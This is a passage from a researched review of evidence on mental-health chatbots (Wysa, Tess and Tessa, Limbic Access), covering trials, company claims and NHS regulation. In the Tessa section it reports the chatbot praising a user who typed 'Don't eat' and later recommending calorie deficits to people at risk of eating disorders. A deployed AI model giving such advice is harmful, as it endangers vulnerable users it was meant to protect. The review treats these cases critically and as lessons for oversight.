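Low use is another possible explanation. Of the 30 people analysed in the Wysa group, 12 never used the app. The other 18 completed a median of 11 sessions, and one sent 1,180 messages. People who dropped out of the trial may have used the app less than those analysed. The team interviewed only four participants, who all found the chatbot repetitive and predictable and said it remembered earlier conversations inconsistently. One got what they wanted "about 30% of the time".

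At least one co-author, Emma Taylor, works for Wysa, which makes the unflattering result more credible. Data collection ended in July 2023, a year before the company launched its generative service, so the complaints about repetition may not apply to newer versions. A new trial would be needed to show that those versions reduce depression.

MacNeill and colleagues had a better result in a four-week randomised trial of 68 Canadian adults with arthritis or diabetes, which Im and Woo (2025) summarise in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Depression and anxiety improved more with Wysa than in the comparison group, but MacNeill and colleagues reported neither an effect size nor how much people used the app. Both trials are consistent with a small benefit from Wysa. A further evaluation is planned in rural India,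 where the research charity Wellcome is paying £5.3 million to adapt the app for adolescent girls and test it.

### Studies without random assignment

Leo and colleagues (2022) followed 61 orthopaedic patients with symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Wysa for two months. In a press release citing this research, Wysa (2022) described the app as more effective than standard orthopaedic care and comparable to in-person counselling. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to treatments. Patients who agreed to try an app may have been in less pain or more hopeful about psychological help than the others, and either difference could explain a better result.

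Independent research on Wysa was scarce in 2023. When Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar published their survey that year, the company listed six studies of the app, and only one had no company author. That one was apparently the orthopaedic study, described as independent in the press release.

One of the best-known studies has the weakest design. *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, 2018) compared heavy and light users of the public app, using data from 129 people over about eight weeks. Depression scores fell in both groups, but more among heavy users. A review, *Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, gives the effect size as 0.63 and notes that the groups were small and unequal.

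The trouble is that users decided for themselves how much to use the app, and the reasons for their choice may also affect their recovery. Suppose 100 people download an app that does nothing. Fifty of them are already recovering, perhaps because they have started a new job or a course of medication, and their PHQ-9 scores will fall by 6 points whatever they do. The other 50 are stuck, and theirs will fall by 2. People who are recovering have more energy for daily exercises, so 40 of them become high users, compared with only 10 of those who are stuck. The average improvements are then:

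High users: (40 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 5.2 points

Low users: (10 × 6 + 40 × 2) / 50 = 2.8 points

The high users improve by 2.4 points more, although the app had no effect on anyone. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, this is an effect size of about 0.5, close to the one in the study. Self-selection can also hide a real benefit, if people stop using the app once they feel better. The data cannot show which of these happened, and recruiting more users would not help.

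Meinert and colleagues were right to count the 12 patients who never opened Wysa in the Wysa group, because moving them to the comparison group would have introduced self-selection into a randomised trial.

Wysa's staff used much the same design again in 2026. *Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care* (Sinha, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by company employees, compared people seeing a Wysa coach who also used the app's other features with those who did not. The people who used the features completed far more coaching sessions. On its home page, the company instead presents this as the effect of having access to the app, with an average of 6.57 sessions for people with access and 0.55 for people with coaching alone. An average of 0.55 also means that at least 45% of the second group never completed a session, and people who gave up that early had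 little opportunity to use the features between sessions.

### The company's figures

Wysa advertises several other results to health services and employers. Most of them rest on its own records.

| Claim on Wysa's website | Basis |
|---|---|
| 98% of NHS clients say its tools help them feel better | Feedback from users, with no comparison group |
| 91% of people who start a self-referral complete it | Wysa's records from NHS services |
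| 30 minutes saved per assessment | Wysa's own estimate; it gave NICE a figure of 16 to 21 minutes |
| 55% more self-referrals | One provider, after it adopted the product |
| Users 2.9 times more likely to attend their next coaching session | Sinha and colleagues' comparison of users and non-users of app features |
| 33% fewer lost-time days | No study named beside the claim |

The coaching figure also has a statistical problem. Sinha and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 2.91, which does not mean that people were 2.9 times more likely to complete a session. If half the people in one group completed a session, an odds ratio of 2.91 would mean that about 74% of the other group did, making them about one and a half times as likely to complete one.

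The estimate of time saved matters most to the NHS. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the evidence for the referral assistant came from three responses by the company, none of it comparative or from published research, and the committee considered the net saving uncertain. But at a few pounds per referral, the assistant would pay for itself by saving a few minutes of a clinician's time, so it could be worth buying even if the company's estimate is much too high. A study in the ISRCTN trial registry is designed to measure clinicians' time and compare referral numbers before and after services introduce the assistant. This would improve on the company's estimates, but other changes at a service over the same months could still affect the result.

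### Regulatory status

In May 2022 the FDA gave a Wysa chatbot breakthrough designation, the same status as Woebot's WB001. The chatbot delivers CBT to adults with chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. Wysa has since added a note to its press release explaining that the designation is not a general approval of its products. As of December 2026, the company does not appear to have obtained FDA marketing authorisation for the device.

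Wysa makes a more modest claim for its public app. In its 2025 instructions, the company describes the app as wellbeing support, states that it does not prevent or treat any specific condition, and warns against relying on it in a crisis or using it for severe and enduring mental illness. This wording matters legally because regulators decide whether software is a medical device largely from the purpose its maker gives it. The wording is hard to reconcile with some of Wysa's marketing to clinicians, in which the company promises that patients who keep using its self-help tools after discharge can reduce their risk of relapse.

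In the UK, the referral assistant is a Class I medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) describes devices in this class as low-risk and self-certified, meaning the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and no outside body has to assess it first. Wysa also says that it meets DCB 0129, an NHS standard that requires software makers to document how they manage risks to patients. The standard does not require them to show that their products reduce depression or anxiety.

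## Tess and Tessa: trial results and the withdrawal of an eating-disorder chatbot

Tess is a mental-health chatbot that works by text message. Michiel Rauws founded its maker, X2AI of San Francisco, which later took the name Cass. The company sold access to Tess to employers, universities and health systems, and adapted the scripts for them. University researchers used the same platform to build Tessa, a program to prevent eating disorders. Tessa did fairly well in a randomised trial of 700 women. In May 2023 the charity that offered it to the public took it offline because it had been giving dieting advice.

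### Scripted exercises by text message

Tess runs over text messages, Facebook Messenger or Slack, so users don't need a separate app. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* that mental-health professionals write the content and match each piece to an emotion and a topic. The software then picks the piece that fits the user's message, for example a relaxation exercise for an anxious student.

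Tess then asks whether the exercise helped, and the software codes the answer as positive, negative or neutral. If a user liked a CBT exercise but not one on self-compassion, Tess offers more CBT. It also records past exercises to avoid repeating them, and may ask later in the week whether the user has practised, according to X2AI's *Tess FAQ*. Machine learning affects which script a user gets but does not write the scripts.

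The scripts come in modules. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*, which examined how 354 people used the depression modules, lists one on distorted thinking with 56 chatbot messages, a body-scan meditation with 33, and a "depression diet" module with 27 messages of eating tips. The study only described usage, so it cannot show whether anyone's depression improved.

In 2018 the Monterey County Health Department in California was offering Tess to patients on its waiting list and between therapy sessions, according to X2AI's *X2 Commitment Statement* (2018). Rauws's undated speaker biography for the National Alliance claims that more than 8 million people "have paid access". Like Wysa's "lives covered", this figure probably includes many people who never sent a message.

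### The student trial

Fulmer and colleagues recruited 75 students from 15 US universities, and 74 completed the trial. A computer assigned 24 of them to two weeks of Tess with daily messages, 26 to four weeks with less frequent ("biweekly") messages, and 24 to an e-book on student depression. The researchers renamed the chatbot Zara in case any students had come across Tess before. They modelled the trial on the first Woebot trial and used the same e-book, so their trial has the same weak comparison.

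Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell in the two-week Tess group and rose in the e-book group, a statistically significant difference with an effect size of 0.68. The paper reports no significant difference in depression for the four-week group. Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell in both Tess groups and rose in the e-book group, and both differences were significant.

The depression result compares the two-week Tess group, retested after two weeks, with the e-book group, retested after four. Students' moods can change a good deal in two weeks, particularly near exams, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Tess from the effect of timing. The anxiety result from the four-week group is more trustworthy because that group answered at the same time as the e-book group, but the two groups started with different average GAD-7 scores, 7.5 for Tess and 9.5 for the e-book.

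The students also had mild symptoms, with average starting PHQ-9 scores between 6.7 and 8.2. X2AI later advertised a 13% reduction in depression, as Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar note. If that figure comes from this trial, it amounts to about one point on the PHQ-9.

Students exchanged an average of about 285 messages with Tess, and 86% were satisfied overall, compared with 60% of the e-book group. But 11 of the 50 complained that it misunderstood them or could not handle an unexpected answer, and 12 found the conversation unnatural. The researchers had restricted changes to the software during the trial, which kept it stable while they measured its effects but prevented them from fixing these errors as they came up.

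The trial was not independent. X2AI supplied the data, and Rauws and the company's director of psychology were among the authors. An undated page on X2AI's website lists the lead author, Russell Fulmer, as a psychology consultant to the company.

Nearly eight years later, Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, deleted a sentence from the paper that quoted Tess's reply to a lonely user. The reply opened with the same words as Woebot's in the 2017 paper. The authors called this an oversight. They could not replace the quotation with a real one because the chat transcripts no longer existed. X2AI had a seven-year retention policy and had since gone out of business. At the journal's request, they also reworded their descriptions of the questionnaires to differ from the Woebot paper's. None of this changes the reported scores, but nobody can now check what Tess sent to the students.

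In a second trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students*, Klos, Escoredo and colleagues (2021) compared students in Argentina who used Tess for eight weeks with students who received a book on depression. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety.

### A version for children with obesity

Nemours Children's Health System in the United States used Tess to support young patients with obesity or prediabetes between appointments. The chatbot's scripts encouraged them to keep to their weight-management goals. Stephens, Joerin and Werk tested whether this was practical with patients aged 9 to 18. Their feasibility study could not show whether the patients became healthier.

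Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar summarise three objections from a published commentary: Tess did not yet have enough labelled data to deliver therapy reliably; the study had not dealt adequately with safety and privacy, which matter more when the users are children; and the age range was too wide for one program, because children grow quickly and at different rates in those years. The last objection seems especially strong for advice about food, since a nine-year-old has little say over what the family eats.

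X2AI was therefore already supplying weight-management scripts to one client when it began hosting a program for people whom such advice could harm.

### How researchers built Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded Tessa in 2018. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St Louis, helped lead the team developing it. They started from Student Bodies, an online CBT course for women at risk of an eating disorder. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach many people. The team hoped a chatbot could do part of the moderator's job.

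*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting program, Body Positive, which had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. Tessa started the conversations in a fixed order, and users were encouraged to complete two a week. The team wrote the replies in advance. An X2AI algorithm classified each user's answer as positive, negative or unsure, which helped to select the reply. X2AI's wider platform also supplied some ready-made modules, including one for crises triggered by certain keywords.

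Prewritten replies were also risky, because their writers had expected positive answers and written praise in response. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the stored reply told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". Another user said she had felt best about her body "when I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa replied that it was awesome she could recognise such a moment.

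Seven of the authors found these exchanges by dividing up the transcripts and reading them. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral remarks. For example, Tessa would now respond to "Don't eat" by thanking the user for thinking about the question. This was safer, but Tessa still had no useful response for a user who planned to starve.

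Some repairs caused new faults. In January 2020 the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number, and the unsubscribe function stopped working properly. One user typed "STOP" and "NO MORE MESSAGES" but got the reminder again. By spring the program was much more reliable, with only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. Chan and colleagues still recommended that developers keep reading transcripts after a chatbot is finished, because any later change could introduce unexpected problems.

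### The trial of 700 women

Fitzsimmons-Craft's team randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Lower with Tessa (d = 0.20) | Lower with Tessa (d = 0.19) |
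| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Lower with Tessa (d = 0.29) | No significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times higher with Tessa | 2.13 times higher with Tessa |

Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal, even though adopting that ideal was one of the two risk factors the program was supposed to reduce.

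The effects on symptoms were small, but they can still be worthwhile in a cheap prevention program. The result on new eating disorders is more impressive. If 80% of the waitlist group had remained free of an eating disorder, an odds ratio of 2.13 would put the Tessa group at about 89%. The plausible range for the odds ratio, 1.26 to 3.59, runs from a slight benefit to a large one. As in other waitlist trials, regular contact may account for some of the benefit.

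C. Barr Taylor, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that he was surprised by how well the chatbot had worked. NEDA had agreed to make it available to the public.

### From the trial to NEDA's website

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not already have one. Cass, formerly X2AI, ran the program for NEDA for free. Later that year, Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

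Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorders association in Massachusetts, made the first known complaint in October 2022. She sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa advised eating fruit between meals instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Cass quickly removed the text.

NEDA also had a helpline staffed by a few employees and a changing roster of 90 to 165 volunteers. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year. Demand had more than doubled since the pandemic began, many callers were in crisis, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. On 31 March 2023, four days after the staff formally notified NEDA of their union, NEDA told them it would close the service. According to Fortune (2023), managers cited legal liability and waiting times and denied any connection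 with the union, while former workers told reporters the decision was anti-union.

NEDA later insisted that Tessa had never been a replacement for the helpline. This is hard to reconcile with the March call, on which its board chair told staff about "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. An email to volunteers on the day of the call used similar language. Whether Tessa was replacing the helpline matters for safety because helpline callers often already have an eating disorder, and the researchers had excluded such people from Tessa's intended audience.

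News of the closure brought many new visitors to the chatbot. One of them, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to NPR reporting carried by WYSU in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Gizmodo reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice and posted screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

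NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, initially blamed "bad actors" trying to trick the program. She told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off script. That is about 25 messages, and most of the 25,000 probably had nothing to do with dieting. A better measure would be how often Tessa gave such advice to people who asked about food or weight, but NEDA did not publish that figure. Maxwell's first question was also one of the most obvious a visitor could ask, not an attempt to trick the program.

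### What the parties agree on, and what they don't

The parties now agree that the version in the trial could send only replies that people had written beforehand, and that the version on NEDA's website in May 2023 could also compose new answers with generative AI, through what Rauws called an "enhanced question and answer feature". WMAR reported that Fitzsimmons-Craft looked at Maxwell's screenshots and thought the diet advice had come from AI-generated text outside the original program.

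They disagree about who knew. The accounts below are from WYSU.

| Question | NEDA | Cass | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did NEDA agree to the generative feature? | No; Cass never told it and it would have refused | Yes; the change was part of the contract | Their own design had no such feature |
| Where did the 2022 snack advice come from? | Never in the scripts by the program's experts | A prewritten script, not generative AI | They did not write it |
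| Was there another incident in early 2023? | Thompson did not know which one Rauws meant | Yes; NEDA reported it and Cass fixed it | No account given |

The first dispute depends on a contract that does not appear to be public. Thompson told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" could have produced the advice. If the quotation is accurate, even he did not at first connect the advice with his company's upgrade. Both sides could be sincere if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what this one involved.

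The researchers also seem to have been unaware that Cass had changed Tessa in 2022. In WHYY's May 2023 report, Fitzsimmons-Craft says that Tessa cannot "go off the rails" because it has a limited set of replies, which was true of the program her team had tested but not of the changed version.

The snack advice may have come from a script written for a different group of patients, though none of the parties has confirmed this. Tess already had a module of eating tips for depression and a version for children trying to manage their weight, and keywords could trigger material from the wider platform during a Tessa conversation. If that is what happened, a chatbot can give dangerous advice without generative AI, and Cass's explanation and the researchers' denial are both correct.

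*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues instead that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge users' answers. Chan and colleagues had themselves called Tessa a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped to choose among existing replies, so it could not invent a calorie target, although the early transcripts show that it could choose a bad reply.

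### Testing one version and running another

*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, cites the case as evidence that flaws can appear even in tools validated by randomised trials. This is true but slightly misleading, because the trial of 700 women did not test the generative feature and so provided no evidence about it. The mistake was to treat the trial as support for a version of Tessa that included that feature.

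Forbidding changes after a trial would prevent useful corrections. Fulmer and colleagues froze Tess and had to leave its misunderstandings in place, while Chan and colleagues made Tessa safer by editing it month after month. But some changes are large enough to need new evidence. Replacing "Great!" with "Thanks" affects one reply, but letting a model compose answers affects every question a user might ask, so the result counts as a new product for the purposes of evidence. Medical-device rules make a similar distinction between minor and major modifications. Some generative chatbots have since gone through trials of their own.

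Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Cass's feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers, and that the weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. These precautions address the risk of false information, but the problem was mainly the audience. A deficit of 500 calories a day is ordinary advice for an adult who wants to lose weight, but it is dangerous for people with eating disorders, who were likely to be reading it. A test with a few typical questions from such people would probably have exposed the problem.

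Continued transcript review might also have caught it. Chan and colleagues' reviewers each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month in two hours or less. At that rate, one reviewer would have needed about 12 hours to read the 25,000 messages Thompson mentioned.

### Tessa and Cass today

NEDA planned to keep Tessa offline until it and the researchers had revalidated all the content. As of December 2026, the chatbot does not appear to have returned. Fitzsimmons-Craft is still working on the idea as principal investigator of a randomised trial, listed by Veeva, of a prevention chatbot for 400 adolescents aged 13 to 17 who are at risk of an eating disorder. Other rule-based programs have reached the public, including JEM, which teaches people about body image and eating disorders and is in use in Australia and Canada. Its users reported high satisfaction in a six-month survey with no control group,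 *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*.

It is unclear whether Cass still offers anything. An undated listing on Healthie, a marketplace for health software, advertises a customisable wellness chatbot that also handles intake, follow-up and triage and provides 24-hour support. But the August 2026 correction, which Rauws co-authored, states that X2AI is "no longer in business". The correction does not mention Cass, so the service may have continued under another company, or the listing may be out of date.

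## Limbic Access: intake and triage for NHS Talking Therapies

Limbic Access is a chatbot that takes referrals for NHS Talking Therapies. It offers no therapy and is used only until a clinician begins the patient's first assessment. Limbic, a London company, sells it to individual services. NICE reported in July 2025 that about 40% of England's 155 services, or roughly 60, used it. NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) reports more than 350,000 referrals through Limbic Access by early that year, nearly twice the total for Wysa's competing assistant.

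### How people get into NHS Talking Therapies

NHS Talking Therapies received 1.83 million referrals in 2023/24. GPs and other professionals can refer patients, but most people refer themselves by phone, email or a form on the service's website. Staff then check whether the person is in danger, whether the service covers their age and GP practice, and whether talking therapy is likely to suit them. In some services, an administrator does the checks and passes any warning signs to a clinician. In others, a clinician reads every referral or leaves all the checks until the first assessment.

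That assessment is usually a phone call of 45 to 60 minutes. A trained clinician identifies the main problem and discusses treatment, which ranges from guided self-help to a course of CBT or counselling. The programme's manual requires everyone to have this assessment before treatment starts. The clinician often spends part of the call collecting information that the service could have gathered earlier, by confirming personal details, reading out the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions and typing in the answers. In the data NICE reviewed, the personal details took about 3.9 minutes and the questionnaires 4.6. An assessment costs the NHS £186 on average, or £3 to £4 a minute.

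### One patient's referral

A man might visit his local service's website late one evening. The chatbot opens automatically on the page and first asks his age and location. If he is too young or lives outside the area, it tells him so and directs him elsewhere. This check does not consider his symptoms.

The chatbot then collects his contact details and demographic information. It now has everything the service needs to accept a referral, and it asks whether he would also like to answer some questions about his mental health. If he declines, it submits the referral as it stands.

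If the patient agrees, he describes his problem in his own words and fills in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a short questionnaire on how much his symptoms disrupt his work and social life. In the current version, a machine-learning model uses his answers to estimate which problems he most likely has, and the chatbot adds a questionnaire for the relevant anxiety disorder. If his answers suggest he is at risk, the software alerts staff.

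Some services also let him book his assessment directly in their calendar. They offer this only after the clinical questions, because the right kind of appointment depends on his answers, such as his response to the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts. The software then adds a report of his scores, risk level and likely problems to his health record, for the clinician to read before the call.

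| Decision | Limbic Access | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person eligible? | Checks age and location | Judge risk and suitability |
| What else should the service ask? | Selects extra questionnaires | Ask further questions at assessment |
| How urgent is the case? | Calculates scores and sends alerts | Respond to alerts and decide what to do |
| What is the main problem? | Suggests likely problems | Decide, after the assessment |
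| Which treatment? | No role | Agree it with the patient |

The first row caused some argument at NICE. Clinical experts told its committee that turning people away without a clinical assessment goes against the programme's manual, and the companies replied that their products do not automatically exclude anyone. But Limbic's own researchers describe the chatbot directing ineligible people out of the service. The companies' and researchers' accounts can both be true if those people can still phone the service.

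The problems the model suggests may bias clinicians, because one who reads "social anxiety" before a call may listen for it. Limbic tested this with 40 cases, in half of which the model had picked the wrong questionnaire, and concluded that the suggestions did not appear to bias clinicians. Twenty wrong suggestions are too few to rule out bias, because even if one in ten misled the clinician, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no such error.

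The suggestions also explain why Limbic Access is in a higher medical-device class than Wysa's assistant. Software that helps a clinician process patient data can be in the self-certified Class I, but software whose stated purpose or typical use extends to direct diagnosis is likely to fall in Class IIa. Limbic Access moved up to Class IIa, and NICE describes it as the only intake tool in its assessment that the MHRA had audited. NICE left the suggestion feature out of its evaluation because the manual reserves that decision for clinicians.

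### The study of 64,862 patients

Limbic first piloted the chatbot with 7,176 patients at one provider. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) then analysed records from November 2021 to August 2022 at nine services run by another organisation, Everyturn Mental Health. Of the 64,862 patients, 21,568 had referred themselves through Limbic Access. The other 43,294 came by phone, web form, GP or another route.

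The last column of the table compares Limbic Access users who completed the optional clinical questions with those who did not.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes | Clinical questions completed / not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes | 40.6 / 52.8 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days | 15.0 / 20.2 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days | No significant difference |
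| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% | No significant difference |
| Changed treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% | No significant difference |
| Reliable recovery | 58.0% | 27.4% | 58.7% / 46.9% |

The shorter assessments are the most believable result, because a clinician who already has the scores does not need to read out the questions. But Everyturn also used those scores to book shorter appointments for people with milder symptoms, so part of the time saved came from its booking policy. A service that gives everyone an hour might save less.

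Limbic attributes 8.5 of the 12.7 minutes saved to simpler data collection and the other 4.2 to disorder-specific questionnaires and suggested problems. This breakdown does not fit the study that produced the 12.7-minute figure, because Rollwage and colleagues studied the older Class I version, which had neither the questionnaires nor the suggested problems.

Services should collect the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 again if more than two weeks pass before the assessment. Limbic Access users waited 15 days on average, so many would have needed to answer the same questions twice.

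The recovery result is by far the largest and the hardest to believe. "Reliable recovery" means a patient's scores fell by more than chance would explain and ended below the clinical cut-off. A better-informed first phone call seems unlikely to double the share of patients who achieve this after a course of therapy.

The study's data suggest another explanation. Among Limbic Access users who did not complete the clinical questions, 46.9% of those who finished treatment recovered, almost 20 percentage points more than among people who came by other routes. Their clinicians had little more information than with any other referral, so the information the chatbot collects cannot explain that gap. It more likely arises because people who refer themselves through a chatbot differ from those who phone or whose GP refers them. They may, for instance, be more motivated or have fewer other problems.

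Limbic Access users had milder problems on average than patients who came by other routes. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for this using the level of treatment each patient received. This is a crude measure, since two people at the same level can have very different scores. Staff also choose the level after the assessment, so the chatbot's report may have influenced it. The researchers could not adjust for age, ethnicity or other personal characteristics because they had no such information on patients who came by other routes.

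In an earlier study, Limbic found that recovery rates rose across whole providers that used Limbic Access, compared with similar providers that did not. If the chatbot had only attracted patients who were going to recover anyway, the provider's overall rate should not have changed. This is better evidence than the later study's comparison of individual patients, but providers chose whether to buy the chatbot, and those that invest in new software may be improving in other ways too. Most of the researchers in both studies worked for Limbic.

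### The patients who skipped the questions

To investigate why the chatbot helped, researchers compared the 20,860 Limbic Access users who completed all the clinical questions with the 686 who did not. Both groups had chosen to use the chatbot, which removes one important source of bias, and they were similar in severity, age, gender, ethnicity, disability and previous treatment.

Patients who completed the questions waited five days less for their assessment, probably because only they could book online. Those who did not complete them waited 20.2 days, compared with 17.4 days for people who never used the chatbot.

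The recovery result depends on very few people. Only 153 of the 686 finished treatment during the study, and about 72 of them recovered. If 18 more had recovered, the difference between the groups would have disappeared. Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few people, the study could also easily have missed a real effect on changes of treatment.

Patients also chose whether to answer. When 32 former patients tried the chatbot for a separate study, 12 found the list of questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally difficult. Someone too tired or distressed to finish a questionnaire may also struggle with the exercises that CBT therapists set between sessions. That would lower the recovery rate of the 686 even if clinicians did not use the answers.

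### More referrals, and from whom

Limbic's second large study, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the chatbot brings in people who would not otherwise have sought help. It compared 14 services that introduced Limbic Access with 14 similar ones that used a web form, counting about 129,400 referrals in total over the three months before and after each launch. Nature Medicine published a revised version in 2024.

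Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the services with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others, according to The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review of the published paper. Habicht and colleagues report these as increases of 15% and 6%, but the first is 17.5%. They appear to have divided the 5,380 extra referrals by the later total instead of the earlier one. If referrals had grown only as fast in the services with the chatbot as in the others, those services would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals over three months, or about 250 per service.

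The increases among minority groups attracted the most attention. Limbic's summary for the publisher, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, puts them at 179% for non-binary people and 29% for ethnic minorities. In the 2023 preprint, the figures were 235% and 31%.

Such percentages mean little without the numbers of people behind them, which can be estimated from the preprint's odds ratios. The uncertainty of an odds ratio depends on the four counts used to calculate it:

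(standard error)² = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

Here a and b are referrals of non-binary people before and after the launch, and c and d are the same counts for women. Because c and d are so large, their terms are negligible. The preprint gives an odds ratio of 2.83 with a plausible range of 2.26 to 3.55, which implies a standard error of about 0.114. An increase of 235% means that b is 3.35 times a. Solving the equation gives about 100 referrals of non-binary people before the launch and 335 after.

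The same method gives starting numbers for the other groups. The table applies the published percentages to these numbers, assuming the revision did not change them much.

| Group | Change with chatbot | Change without | Estimated referrals before launch | Estimated extra referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% | 100 | 180 |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% | 1,000 | 390 |
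| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% | 570 | 230 |

The non-binary figure therefore represents about 13 extra people per service over three months. Some may not have been new patients. If a service's old form or phone staff did not ask about gender identity and the chatbot asked everyone, the recorded number would rise without any change in who sought help. The increases among Asian and Black patients are better evidence that the chatbot widened access, because they involve more people and services are more likely to have recorded ethnicity consistently.

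This design is stronger than the Everyturn study's because it includes before-and-after data from a comparison group, but the researchers did not randomly assign which services got the chatbot. Their statistical test also treated each referral as independent, although the comparison was between two sets of 14 services. A local advertising campaign in one or two large services could have shifted the total. Five of the six authors were employees with shares in the company, and the sixth was a paid consultant to it.

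It is also unclear how much of the increase was due to AI. The chatbot opens automatically on the service's home page, while Habicht and colleagues describe the usual web forms as hard to find. A web form that opened automatically might have brought in many of the same people. The published paper includes a randomised experiment comparing the chatbot with a web form and with an interactive chatbot without AI. Participants rated the AI version highest, but as The Mental Elf notes, they were only imagining that they needed a referral. The experiment did not test which version would lead more people to apply.

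Habicht and colleagues looked for reasons in 42,332 user comments. Their sorting software put 89% in positive categories, most often for saying that the process was easy or quick. People from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, and Asian and Black users were more likely to write that the questions had made them realise they needed help. But only people who had completed a referral could comment, the average comment was 51 characters long, and the software was only moderately accurate.

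Jacqueline Sin, a researcher at City, University of London with no declared conflict of interest, pointed out in a Nature Medicine commentary, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (2024), that a web form does not involve a human either, so the absence of a human cannot explain why the chatbot did better. Sin suggested instead that the chatbot's encouraging messages kept people going through a long list of difficult questions.

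### Whether more referrals lead to more treatment

Sin's main objection was that the study stopped too early. She wrote that the chatbot had led more people to complete a referral, "But to what end?" If a service has no more therapists than before, extra referrals may only move the bottleneck from the website to the waiting list.

Habicht and colleagues had partly anticipated this. The share of referred people who got an assessment did not change significantly after the launch, and the published version reported no significant change in waiting times. These results are reassuring, but with only 14 services in each group, the study could have missed a moderate deterioration. A three-month follow-up is also too short to show much about treatment, since patients in the Everyturn study waited about 11 weeks for their first session.

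The preprint nevertheless claims that about 14,000 additional patients had "found their way into treatment" because of the chatbot. This number appears to be 9% of the 157,000 people who had used it by then, based on the 9-percentage-point difference in growth between the two sets of services. It is therefore an estimate of extra referrals, not extra treatment. Only about half the patients in the Everyturn study started treatment. At that rate, 14,000 extra referrals would lead to about 7,000 more people starting treatment, and only if the services had enough staff to see them.

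Sin also worried about people who cannot or will not refer themselves online, who often have the most severe symptoms or the least money. NICE concluded that the chatbots were unlikely to disadvantage anyone as long as services kept other routes open, but its public survey suggests that services do not always make those routes obvious. Asked about digital intake tools in general, 49% of respondents said they had not been offered an alternative, 42% were unsure and 9% remembered being offered one.

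### NICE's verdict and the missing trial

NICE's three-year conditional recommendation covers Limbic Access on the same terms as Wysa's assistant. It applies to people aged 16 and over, and Limbic must confirm every year that it is collecting the evidence NICE asked for. The committee had ten sources of evidence on Limbic Access, but only the two studies described above were large and peer-reviewed. Most of the rest came from the company.

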